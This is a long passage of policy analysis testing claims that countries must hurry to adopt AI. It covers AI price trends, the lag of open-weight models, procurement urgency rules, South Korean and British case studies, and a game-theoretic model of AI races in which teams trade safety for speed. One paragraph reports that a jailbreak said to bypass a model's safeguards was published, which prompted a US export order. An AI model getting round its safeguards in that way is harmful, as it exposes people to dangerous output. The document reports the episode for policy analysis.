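A gamble that succeeds also looks like foresight afterward. The National Academies' *The Taiwanese Approach* reports that Patrick Windham, speaking at an Academies symposium, called Taiwan's chip industry "a rare success story" and said the government deserved credit for acting at the right time. But people who cite Taiwan as proof that early bets succeed seldom mention that the same government made biotechnology a priority in 1982, on the advice of an expert group that also guided its chip program. Thirty years later, biotechnology brought in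 0.42 percent of the science park's revenue, while semiconductors brought in 68 percent.

Claims without dates are also hard to test, because events can make them look right but never clearly wrong. Lee Byung-chul said that the Korean electronics industry could not survive by only assembling parts, and Samsung's success made him look right. But if Samsung had failed and the industry had survived on assembly for another 20 years, his supporters could still have said that the end was coming. The two claims with the clearest dates in the table, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability, were both false, but that may only mean that they were the easiest to check.

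A proper sample would start from documents chosen without knowledge of the outcomes, such as every national technology strategy that 30 governments published between 1980 and 2010. Researchers would extract each claim that named a benefit and a date, and count the undated claims separately. Before looking at any outcomes, they would write down a test for whether the window had closed, for example that no country entering more than five years after the date reached 5% of the market. Two people would then judge each case independently.

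The sample would also have to include countries that ignored the warning, because only their records can be used to measure what countries lost by waiting. If 30 of 100 dated claims proved true, the plausible range for the true share would narrow to 22–40%.

### What the real windows had in common

The most useful difference between these cases is the mechanism behind each claim. In memory chips and batteries, each unit a company made helped it make the next one more cheaply, and outsiders could measure this in prices and factory yields. The two Cold War claims relied on guesses about Soviet weapons. High-definition television shows that a sound mechanism is not enough, because controlling a broadcasting standard would have been valuable if the standard had not become obsolete.

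The successful entrants also had existing industries or skills to build on. Taiwan had an electronics industry, Samsung had learned mass production from consumer electronics, and BYD made rechargeable batteries before it made cars. They could tell fairly soon whether they were making progress from chip sales or car counts. They kept going for years, and their efforts didn't depend on any particular date being right. These patterns come from cases whose outcomes are already known, so they are more useful for questioning a new claim than for confirming it.

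These were also windows for producers. A ministry that buys a chatbot early may learn how to use it, but the supplier gets most of the experience in making it. A government that cites TSMC to justify a quick purchase is comparing a buyer with a producer.

The early entrants generally did not skip trials to save time. Taiwan ran its demonstration factory for about three years before turning it into a company. Samsung started a pilot line for 12-inch wafers in 1997, two to four years before its competitors. It placed its large equipment order only once it was satisfied with the technology, and began mass production in 2001. It still got the discounts that suppliers offered to the first large buyer.

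## How claims about AI windows have held up so far

Most closing-window claims about AI are too recent or too vague to check. One of the few that people can begin to check is a February 2024 warning by a committee of Britain's House of Lords that the government's attention to AI safety might make the country miss its chance. The warning combined several predictions, and some have been much more accurate than others so far.

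### The British warning of 2024

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that there was "a short window to steer the UK towards a positive outcome". The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses while studying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and what Britain should do about them over the next three years. It thought the government had moved too far toward a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. It expected that unless the government gave more weight to opportunity, Britain would fail to benefit from the technology, fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign companies.

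LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI* (2024) reported that Britain could "miss out on the AI goldrush". The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, had put it a little more tentatively. In a statement that the law firm Burges Salmon reproduces, she said Britain should not miss a "potential AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks".

The committee wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), Stowell repeated the call for tests when the Lords debated the inquiry that November, though only for the largest and riskiest models. A minister who remembered only the committee's remarks about a gold rush could have cited the committee to justify weaker safety requirements than it had recommended.

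Some of the committee's reasoning drew on companies with a stake in its conclusions. It cited only the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for its warning about losing commercial advantage to states with different values. Later that year, the firm paid for the website against California's safety bill. But the committee also told the government to guard against "regulatory capture", in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that bind them.

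| Claim | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models far better than those of early 2024 are possible within three years | February 2024 | True |
| Increasingly capable open models will very probably spread | February 2024 | True |
| Without a shift toward opportunity, Britain will fall behind its competitors | February 2024 | Britain is behind, but it already was |
| Without that shift, Britain will depend on foreign firms for a critical technology | February 2024 | Britain is dependent, but so are countries that took other approaches |
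| There is a short window to steer Britain toward a good outcome | February 2024 | Too vague to score |
| Britain may already have missed its chance at frontier language models | November 2024 | Probably right |

These six claims come from one committee and one parliamentary debate, so we can't infer a success rate from them. The two that clearly came true are forecasts about technology. The claims about what Britain would lose are harder to score because they are conditional. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If that was part of the shift the committee wanted, nobody can observe what would have happened without that shift.

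Even if the government had ignored the committee completely, its safety policy would not explain Britain's position well. American companies already led in 2024, as the committee acknowledged. Stowell's own examples in the November debate were about money. The new government had canceled investment in a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and by one estimate France had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60% more than Britain. Yet Stanford HAI counted one notable model each from France and Britain for 2025. This is a crude measure, but it gives no sign that the extra spending brought France near the frontier.

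The last claim in the table comes from Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after the inquiry and asked whether Britain had "already missed the boat" on frontier language models. He suggested building on other people's models instead, for use in health, education and culture. Two months later DeepSeek released R1, so some newcomers could still reach the frontier. But two years on, the leading models, closed and open, come from American and Chinese companies. If Knight was right, Britain had already lost its place at the frontier, and less attention to safety in 2024 could not have saved it. Less attention to safety might still have helped British companies that build applications.

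### Claims that have not come due

In June 2026, South Korea claimed that the next three years are critical for leadership in physical AI. Judging that claim in mid-2029 will require a record of where the country started. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung’s AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) provides part of that record. An Australian tracker of high-impact research ranked South Korea between fourth and eleventh in AI-related technologies, and the country was fourth from last in the OECD at retaining its AI experts.

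If South Korea leads in AI in 2030, that would show its plan had worked, but evidence that the window had closed would have to come from a country that started seriously after mid-2029 and failed.

The claim also covers only a small part of the program the government announced with it. By Theresia's figures, the three megaprojects will cost 1,558 trillion won, of which 800 trillion is for memory-chip plants and 550 trillion for data centers. That leaves at most 208 trillion, or 13%, for physical AI. Even if the three-year deadline is right, it doesn't show how quickly the chip plants and data centers need to be built.

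Europe's deadline comes sooner. Snabe gave it 12 to 18 months to catch up, and that period will be over by the end of May 2028.

### What a year's delay saves

People can already test the reasons a window might close. A common one is that latecomers will lose access to capable AI. If that were happening, AI of a given ability should be getting scarcer or more expensive.

Reaching a given level of AI performance has become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score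 for 0.04 cents a question.

Suppose a national archive wants a model to sort a million old files, each about as hard as one of those questions. At 30 cents each, the job costs $300,000 today. The files will still be there next year, so the archive loses little by waiting. How much it saves depends on which estimate of the price fall applies:

| Estimate of the yearly price fall | Cost after a year | Saving |
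|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, when a level of ability is new (75-fold) | $4,000 | $296,000 |
| Roodman and Bye, average (13-fold) | $23,000 | $277,000 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later (4.7-fold) | $64,000 | $236,000 |
| Zhu, prices adjusted for quality (2.1-fold) | $145,000 | $155,000 |
| Zhu, price of the same model (1.1-fold) | $271,000 | $29,000 |
| Zhu, price per completed task (no fall) | $300,000 | $0 |

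The lower estimates come from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which used 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 2.1-fold a year (0.73 log points). The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. Earlier estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

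Part of the disagreement is about whether the buyer switches models. Roodman and Bye follow whichever model is cheapest at the time, so the archive gets their rate only if it can switch. A buyer that stays with one model gets a rate closer to Zhu's 1.1-fold. A ministry that signs a long contract for a named model can therefore lose most of the benefit of falling prices, whether it signs early or late. A ministry that insists on the newest model will not get the discount either, because Roodman and Bye's figures are for a fixed level of ability.

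The fee for the model may also be a small part of the cost. If an archivist has to check each file for $1, the total falls from $1.30 to about $1.02 a file at the 13-fold rate, a saving of 21%. Low prices also may not last. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies are making large losses, so investors are paying for some of the fall in prices. If the companies later have to make a profit, today's prices could be a real window, but only for jobs that a buyer can finish now, such as the archive's, and not for a service that has to run for ten years.

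The archive should probably wait if it doesn't need the files urgently, unlike a hospital with a tool that helps patients now.

### How far behind the free models are

A non-frontier state can also wait for an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines this delay as the time between the release of the first public closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

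| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026. By then, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached its score, up from 64 on the day of its release. A government that won't use a Chinese model such as Kimi would have to choose Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and accept a lag of 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using a different method based on how long a task the models can complete. Mozilla promotes open software, but its figure is less favorable to open models than Raschka's for Kimi.

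A short lag on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind. They think this changed in the summer of 2026, when the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 became capable of many of the coding and other tasks that Anthropic had built its business on.

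These figures are strong evidence against the claim that late starters lose access to capable models. Since 2024, open-weight models have usually been two to six months behind the leading models. Late starters could still lose access if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, a risk the World Bank illustrates with a chart of their falling share. Governments could also ban them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

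### The cut-off of June 2026

Another reason for haste is dependence on foreign suppliers. Warnings about this dependence have held up better, mainly because of what happened to two American models in June 2026.

At the start of June, Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a more limited version, to the public. The next day someone published a jailbreak on X, a method that supposedly bypassed the model's safeguards against dangerous output. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models.

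The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that checking the nationality of everyone using a shared cloud service was impractical, so Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night, including Americans. By several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips and other hardware.

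Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process. The order did not specify the government's security concerns. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for vetting new models.

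Two weeks after the shutdown, the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

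The episode shows that Washington can cut foreigners off from the best American models within hours, and that partner countries are not exempt. Foreign access still depended on Washington after July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter withdrawing the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models too.

This supports the Lords committee's warning about dependence, but not its explanation. The order did not distinguish between countries that had focused on safety and those that had not. If anything, the episode makes Stowell's "far-off and improbable risks" look closer, since a suspected failure of a model's safeguards led the government to act.

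The order is weaker evidence that a window is closing, because the danger has no deadline. It also covered only two models, and Fable 5 had been public for just three days, so few public services can have relied on it. The advantage of having Fable 5 was short-lived too. On November 4, less than five months after Fable 5's release, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the index that Raschka uses.

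### Which remedy the cut-off supports

People who agree about the danger propose different responses to it, and Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, has supported several. In February 2026 he co-wrote Carnegie's *The Race Worth Winning*, which urged middle powers to compete in using frontier AI. He has also proposed that allied democracies build frontier models together. Reed, introducing an interview with him, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies expected to spend in 2026. The joint project would reduce the danger of another cut-off, but the allies would have no protection while they were building, and they would probably need American chips.

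Leicht also proposes combining Europe's industrial strengths with American frontier models. Caffarra (2026) replies in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would only deepen Europe's dependence.

Forethought, a research organization, suggested that middle powers host data centers for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, and use frontier AI so widely that companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off. The June order showed a weakness in both ideas. It applied to people by nationality, so a French ministry would have lost access even if the model had been running in France. Anthropic did not want to cut anyone off, and neither a contract with the company nor the size of its losses stopped the government. Large losses may have helped keep the interruption short, though nothing in Lutnick's letter indicates this.

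The cheapest precaution is to keep a copy of an open-weight model ready. A ministry that switched to one would be using AI about three months behind the best, or six if it avoided Chinese models. That lag would hardly matter for sorting applications or answering routine questions. But the ministry would have to test its service on the open-weight model in advance, because models with similar scores can make different mistakes. A small country can afford this kind of fallback, unlike a frontier model.

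### In which futures the windows close

The three-month lag may not last. Winter-Levy sorts the possible futures by two variables. One is how fast the best AI improves. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. Together they produce four worlds. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three suggest where they belong:

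| World | Progress | Gap | What would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Access to the best models, for countries with nothing to bargain with |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Markets for industries that are slow to adopt AI |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Access for less favored countries, but slowly enough to negotiate or build |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Very little, and late buyers would benefit from lower prices and others' mistakes |

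In Chokepoint World, leading companies stop others from copying their models, including by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to limit who can use the most powerful systems. The case for hurrying is strongest in this scenario, because a country that waited for a cheap version would get one far behind the leading models.

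At the end of 2026 the world looks more like Transform or Die. Progress is fast, and the gap is about three months by Raschka's figures. But these figures cover only publicly available models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos over worries about cyberattacks. The gap may therefore be much larger for an intelligence service than for a tax office.

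The two variables can also move together. If progress depends mainly on computing power, faster progress would probably widen the leader's advantage, and the world would move toward Chokepoint World. A government could watch for this by tracking how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. If the lag grew from three months to nine, or if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, waiting would become a much worse plan.

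Winter-Levy recommends choices that work well in most of these scenarios, above all a position in the supply chain that the United States can't easily do without. Such positions take many years to build, which is a good reason to start on them early but doesn't justify rushing out a chatbot. A chatbot gives a country no leverage over Washington, which can order the supplier to switch it off.

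## Whether urgent language speeds up public buying

A closing-window claim can be wrong and still make a government buy sooner. The best-known account of how words could do this is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that calling something a security matter is an act, like making a promise. A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of what people value, such as the nation, and asks for permission to break the normal rules. If the audience agrees, the government can do things it would otherwise have to debate, such as keeping a contract secret or awarding it without competitive bidding.

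Urgent language can work even if the threat isn't real, but the audience has to accept the threat. Until it does, the language is only what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call a "securitizing move". President Lee's 2025 budget speech, which talked of "national survival", was such a move. To find out whether it succeeded, a researcher can check whether officials then set a rule aside. Public buying is a good place to look because procurement law lists the exceptions and requires officials to record many of them.

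The theory also largely leaves out one audience, the companies that sell to the government. A government can persuade parliament to waive a rule, but it still needs a company to agree to the contract's terms. Critics such as Didier Bigo add that officials often change security policy through routine paperwork, without any dramatic speech.

### What the law counts as urgent

The most obvious shortcut is a direct award, which skips competition. The European Union's Directive 2014/24 allows this for urgency only if events the buyer could not have foreseen leave no time for a tender. The buyer must not have caused the urgency, and it may buy only what is strictly necessary. If the urgency is less severe, the buyer can cut the minimum time for bids in an open tender from 35 days to 15.

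Britain's Procurement Act 2023 has almost the same test, which the government explains in *Guidance: Direct Award* (2026). The urgency must be "extreme and unavoidable":

- The buyer could not have foreseen it and did not cause it. A buyer who unexpectedly finds contamination on a building site may qualify, but one who simply started too late does not.
- There is no time for a competition, even on the shortened timetable that the law allows in urgent cases.
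- The contract covers only what the emergency requires. The buyer needs a separate procurement for anything longer-term.

The buyer must also publish a notice before making the award, so that other suppliers can question the reasons.

These rules are meant for events like the pandemic. Dhanoya, in *Public procurement and extreme urgency*, notes that the European Commission called in April 2020 for "swift and smart solutions" because demand for the same goods had risen everywhere at once. A closing-window claim about AI will almost always fail the test, partly because a government that has warned for years that a window will close in 2029 can't say it failed to foresee the deadline. Even Snabe's shortest deadline for Europe, 12 months, is 24 times as long as a 15-day bidding period, though preparing a tender and judging the bids take much longer than 15 days.

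Other grounds for a direct award suit AI better, and a buyer can use them without mentioning urgency. In Britain, a buyer can award a contract directly for a prototype, provided the contract doesn't extend to supply in quantity, or for a product that only one supplier has the rights to, provided there is no reasonable alternative. A buyer can also return to an existing supplier if a competitor's product would be incompatible enough to cause disproportionate technical difficulties. So a ministry that hurries its first purchase may later have legal grounds to buy from the same supplier again without competition.

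The broadest exception is for national security. On June 19, 2026, the British government published *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025*, which classes AI as critical to national security alongside steel, shipbuilding and energy infrastructure. The guidance applies to AI purchases of £5 million or more by central government that involve hardware, essential services or sensitive data. Departments may set aside the rules on competition and transparency case by case, in whole or in part. The government argues that Britain cannot guarantee its access to AI without enough control over computing infrastructure. This is close to what securitization theory predicts, except that the government gives no deadline.

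The guidance changes less than it sounds, because the exemption was already in the Act and, as the law firm DWF notes in *National security meets procurement*, the guidance does not expand it. Departments cannot use the exemption for their own economic advantage, and the government tells them to record their reasons in writing. It also tells them to assess the security risks and consult a lead department first, which could slow a purchase. For AI, that department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A month later, the House of Lords was questioning ministers about its disbandment, as Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

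A department that uses the exemption can still test an AI system for as long as it likes, but outsiders may find it harder to learn whether it did. Purchases covered by the exemption include AI in energy, water and health services, where a failure could do serious harm.

### Shortcuts before the contract

South Korea normally requires a preliminary feasibility study before the state pays for a large project. In August 2025 the science ministry waived the study for seven projects that it considered urgent, several of them in AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Four Regional AI Transformation and Demonstration Projects Included* (2025). A year later the government waived the study for an AI data center and a chip cluster. Financial News' *Semiconductor, AI, and Regional Medical School Projects Exempted from Preliminary Feasibility Reviews* (2026) reports that new regional medical schools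 got the same waiver, so projects could qualify without any connection to an AI race.

Edaily's *내년 예타면제 사업, 미래대응기금에 80% 몰려* (2026) puts the total cost of projects that will skip the preliminary feasibility study in 2027 at 138 trillion won, including 110 trillion for a single new fund. Parliament will have fewer ways to check beforehand whether these projects are worth their cost, and no procedure requires re-examining them if they grow.

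For state research projects, the government went further and abolished the preliminary feasibility study in early 2026, after 18 years. Jeong (2026) reports in *예타 사라진 대형 R&D 사업…제대로 안착할까* that large facilities costing 100 billion won or more now go through a staged review instead. The first five projects, which include an AI and computing hub, will still spend eight months in the first stage. Experts also warned that powerful officials could now push through expensive projects just because they wanted them.

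Governments can also shorten consultation. In October 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the public 30 days to comment on a new AI strategy, in what the government called a "national sprint". He had promised the strategy by the end of that year but missed the deadline despite the short consultation.

Signing a memorandum with a supplier is even quicker because it is not a purchase and needs no tender. Vietnam agreed with Nvidia in December 2024 to open an AI research center, according to Chatham House. Vietnam had aimed since 2021 to be among Southeast Asia's top four countries for AI research and applications by 2030, so the agreement came more than three years into its plan and is weak evidence of haste. Indonesia's government wants to avoid depending on foreigners, yet its Sahabat-AI language models came from a partnership that involved Nvidia. In both countries, a supplier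 was working with the government before any competition for larger contracts, and its engineers may help shape what the government later asks for.

Some governments commit to AI projects before the money or the technical standards exist. South Korea chose three groups of companies on August 28, 2026 to run "AI for All", a chatbot service for the whole population. Seo (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that the cabinet approved the science ministry's proposed budget four days later, with 250 billion won for the service in 2027. Parliament's vote was still three months away. A ministry that signs a contract before there are standards for accuracy or security can't include them in it, and then has to pay the supplier for changes or accept the system as it is. South Korea had already had this problem with its AI textbooks.

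### South Korea's computing center

South Korea's national AI computing center is a useful test because the government described it in urgent terms and published a timetable. A presidential committee approved the plan on February 20, 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. The National AI Committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) cites an intensifying global contest for AI supremacy and the need to seize an opportunity in the new phase that DeepSeek had set off. The ministries set dates in April in a joint follow-up plan, *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025).

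| Step | Planned in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies bid | By May 2025 | No bids in May or June, one by October 21 |
| Joint company founded | October 2025 | June 10, 2026 |
| Work begins | November 2025 | Ground broken August 3, 2026 |
| Center opens | By 2027 | Completion due in 2028 |

The first tender closed on May 30 with no bids. The ministry reopened it three days later on the same terms and again received none. According to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*, the terms put companies off. The state wanted 51% of the joint company but capped its own investment at 200 billion won, in a project worth trillions of won. If the joint company closed, the private partners would have to buy out the state's share with interest. Some firms also seemed to be waiting for the next government, according to Asia Business Daily's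 *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. Lee won the presidential election on June 3, the day after the second tender opened.

In August, Yoo (2025) reported in *What South Korea stands to lose from AI project delays* that some in the industry worried such delays were making the country less competitive. The ministry took almost three months to rewrite the terms. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* reports that in September the ministry cut the state's share to less than 30%, removed the buy-out clause and offered larger tax credits. It also dropped a rule requiring half the center's AI chips to be Korean by 2030. A group led by Samsung SDS then made the only bid.

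After that, the project kept to its new schedule. The joint company existed by the middle of 2026, as the ministry had wanted, according to Ahn (2026) in *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*. Some computing service will start in 2027 in an existing Samsung SDS data center.

The project attracted no bidders in two tries despite talk of a global contest, and attracted one only after the ministry improved the terms. The talk may still have made the ministry readier to improve them. In doing so, the state gave up its quota for domestic chips, although the project was meant to make the country more self-reliant. With one bidder, it also had about as much choice as in a direct award.

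Samsung SDS has also been building its own data center in Gumi, which gives a rough comparison. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* that the company announced the investment in January 2026 and began construction by November 2, about 10 months later. The national center took 17 months from the February plan to the start of construction, but only 11 from the third tender. Most of the difference was time lost on terms that no company would accept. The two projects differ in size and funding, so a one-month difference between them means little.

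The same state bought chips much faster. In April 2025 it planned to obtain 10,000 GPUs within the year for 1.46 trillion won. By July it had announced a purchase of 13,000 through three cloud companies for about the same sum, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in an OECD database. Both projects came from the same plan, with the same warnings about global competition, so the warnings can't explain why one took three months and the other more than a year. The chip purchase was simpler because the state paid for the hardware and did not ask companies to share the risk of a new business.

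Budgets have also grown quickly. After the tripling for 2026, the science ministry alone proposed 9.4 trillion won for AI in 2027, 84% more than the year before. According to Seo, its largest item is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 next-generation GPUs. But the urgent language did not bring either budget vote forward. Parliament voted on December 2, the legal deadline, in both 2025 and 2026. It has often missed that deadline, so the talk of a closing window may have helped it vote on time.

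A bigger budget doesn't guarantee that the government buys sooner. The day after the 2026 vote, Kim (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that industry and academics were calling on the state to become an early customer. They argued that money for developing Korean AI would do little for Korean companies without a market for their products.

### Britain's request for a fast track

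In September 2026, British executives requested a fast-track route for urgent national priorities. According to Koopman, they also wanted critical infrastructure not to depend on a single AI model. Meeting that second request would slow buying, because it takes longer to buy and connect two systems than one. Their 90-day deadline for a government plan is December 27, so it is too early to judge the response.

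The government already had a smaller scheme for quick purchases. On August 31, four weeks before the letter, it opened the first four competitions in a £100 million program (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) gives the terms. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most will be for £1–3 million, so the budget could cover roughly 33 to 100 contracts of that size. Start-ups face a shorter application and no minimum turnover, but they must try out their products with public-sector users before wider deployment. One of the competitions is for ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents.

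Sovereign AI, the state-backed unit in charge, promises "cutting through the red tape", but it kept both the competition and the trial. The executives' letter can't have caused the program, because the program came first. The program also does little to meet the executives' request, which was for at least 200 times as much money.

Britain's armed forces have 26 suppliers under contract in a £900 million framework for AI that helps the army make decisions, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. A framework selects suppliers in advance so that the buyer can place later orders without a full tender each time. The government had promised in 2025 to innovate "at a wartime pace", but the war in Ukraine was reason enough to hurry even without such language.

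### Other causes of haste

Urgent language and fast purchases can occur together even if the language has no effect on speed. Suppose a government makes 200 purchases, half of them in election years. In election years, ministers use urgent language for 80 of the 100 purchases, and they rush 60% of purchases both with and without it. In other years, they use it for 20 of the 100 and rush 20% of both kinds. Overall, 52% of the purchases with urgent language are fast, compared with 28% of those without it, and elections account for the entire 24-point gap.

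In South Korea, Lee's election promises on AI committed him to spending quickly, but the change of government seems to have kept some companies out of the computing center's first tender.

Regional politics matters too. The city of Gwangju expected 6,000 jobs from a 600 billion won AI district, and its politicians would have wanted this money even if nobody had mentioned an AI race. When the project was exempted from its feasibility study in August 2025, a banner went up in the city to celebrate, and a photograph in Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju City Finalizes Exemption from Preliminary Feasibility Study* shows the mayor presenting the plans that day.

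A supplier's offer can also determine how quickly a government buys. AP reports that Nvidia's chip deal with South Korea followed a meeting between Lee and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a summit the week before the budget speech. The deal came too late to explain the AI budget, which dated from August, but it could explain why projects using the chips moved faster afterward.

Sometimes there is a real shortage. South Korea canceled the purchase of its sixth national supercomputer five times because GPU prices kept rising, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Supercom 6th Unit to Introduce 8,800 Latest NVIDIA GPUs*. The budget rose 53%, from 292.9 billion won in 2022 to 448.3 billion in 2024. Officials who had seen this had a good reason to order chips quickly in 2025. The case also shows the risk of relying too much on late-mover advantage, because chip prices rose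 in those years even as the price of an answer from an AI model fell.

Officials may also add the urgent language after deciding, and the rules give them a reason to. If the science ministry waives feasibility studies for projects it considers urgent, an official who wants a waiver has to call the project urgent. A British official who wants the security exemption has to write down a security reason. Researchers who searched the files for such words would find them beside most of the exceptions but would learn little about what caused the haste.

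The order of events can at least rule out some explanations. The British government announced the policy behind its guidance on AI and national security in March, in *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised*. This was before the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, so the cutoff did not prompt the policy, even though Britain published the guidance a week after it.

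### What experiments can measure

A survey experiment avoids most of these problems because the researcher randomly assigns who reads the urgent message. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one with 2,000 American adults in 2018 and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Participants read a nationalist message about competition with China, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, a message about humanity's common interests, or, in the control group, none of these. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Only the group that read about the danger of war agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment.

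How people hear about a race can affect what they want done about it, and a message about the dangers of racing can increase support for restraint. But the participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy. They had no budget or legal duties, and they did not have to choose a supplier. No published experiment seems to have tested the officials who buy AI.

To test whether urgent language speeds up public buying, researchers could give 400 procurement officials the same file on an AI system and add a sentence to half the copies warning that the country has 18 months to catch up. Each official would choose between a direct award and an open tender, and say how long a pilot should last. If 30% chose the direct award without the sentence and 40% with it, the effect would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Researchers would need several times as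 many officials to measure a smaller effect, and few countries have that many who buy AI. The officials would also be deciding alone, whereas in a real ministry a lawyer would probably ask whether anyone could have foreseen the deadline.

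## What deadlines do to testing: models and measured cases

A ministry that buys an AI system quickly may still test it for months before anyone uses it. Hardly any research measures whether hurried AI programs do this. But there are mathematical models of AI races and measurements of how deadlines affected drug reviews, government computer projects and the space shuttle.

### A race that one team wins

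*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

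A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, and is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. If µ is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

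Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose that team A's capability is 1.6 and team B's is 1.2. Their choices depend on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. It would also add a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing. A wins by 0.6 to 0.2, with no risk of disaster.
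- If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that number. A wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% chance of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, A cuts its safety to 0.4. At 0.5, A would score 1.1, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. B would take that long shot, because a victory for A is worth nothing to B. Once A is at 0.4, B can only draw level by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. A wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

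A wins every time, so the extra knowledge only makes its victory more dangerous. The formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With µ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
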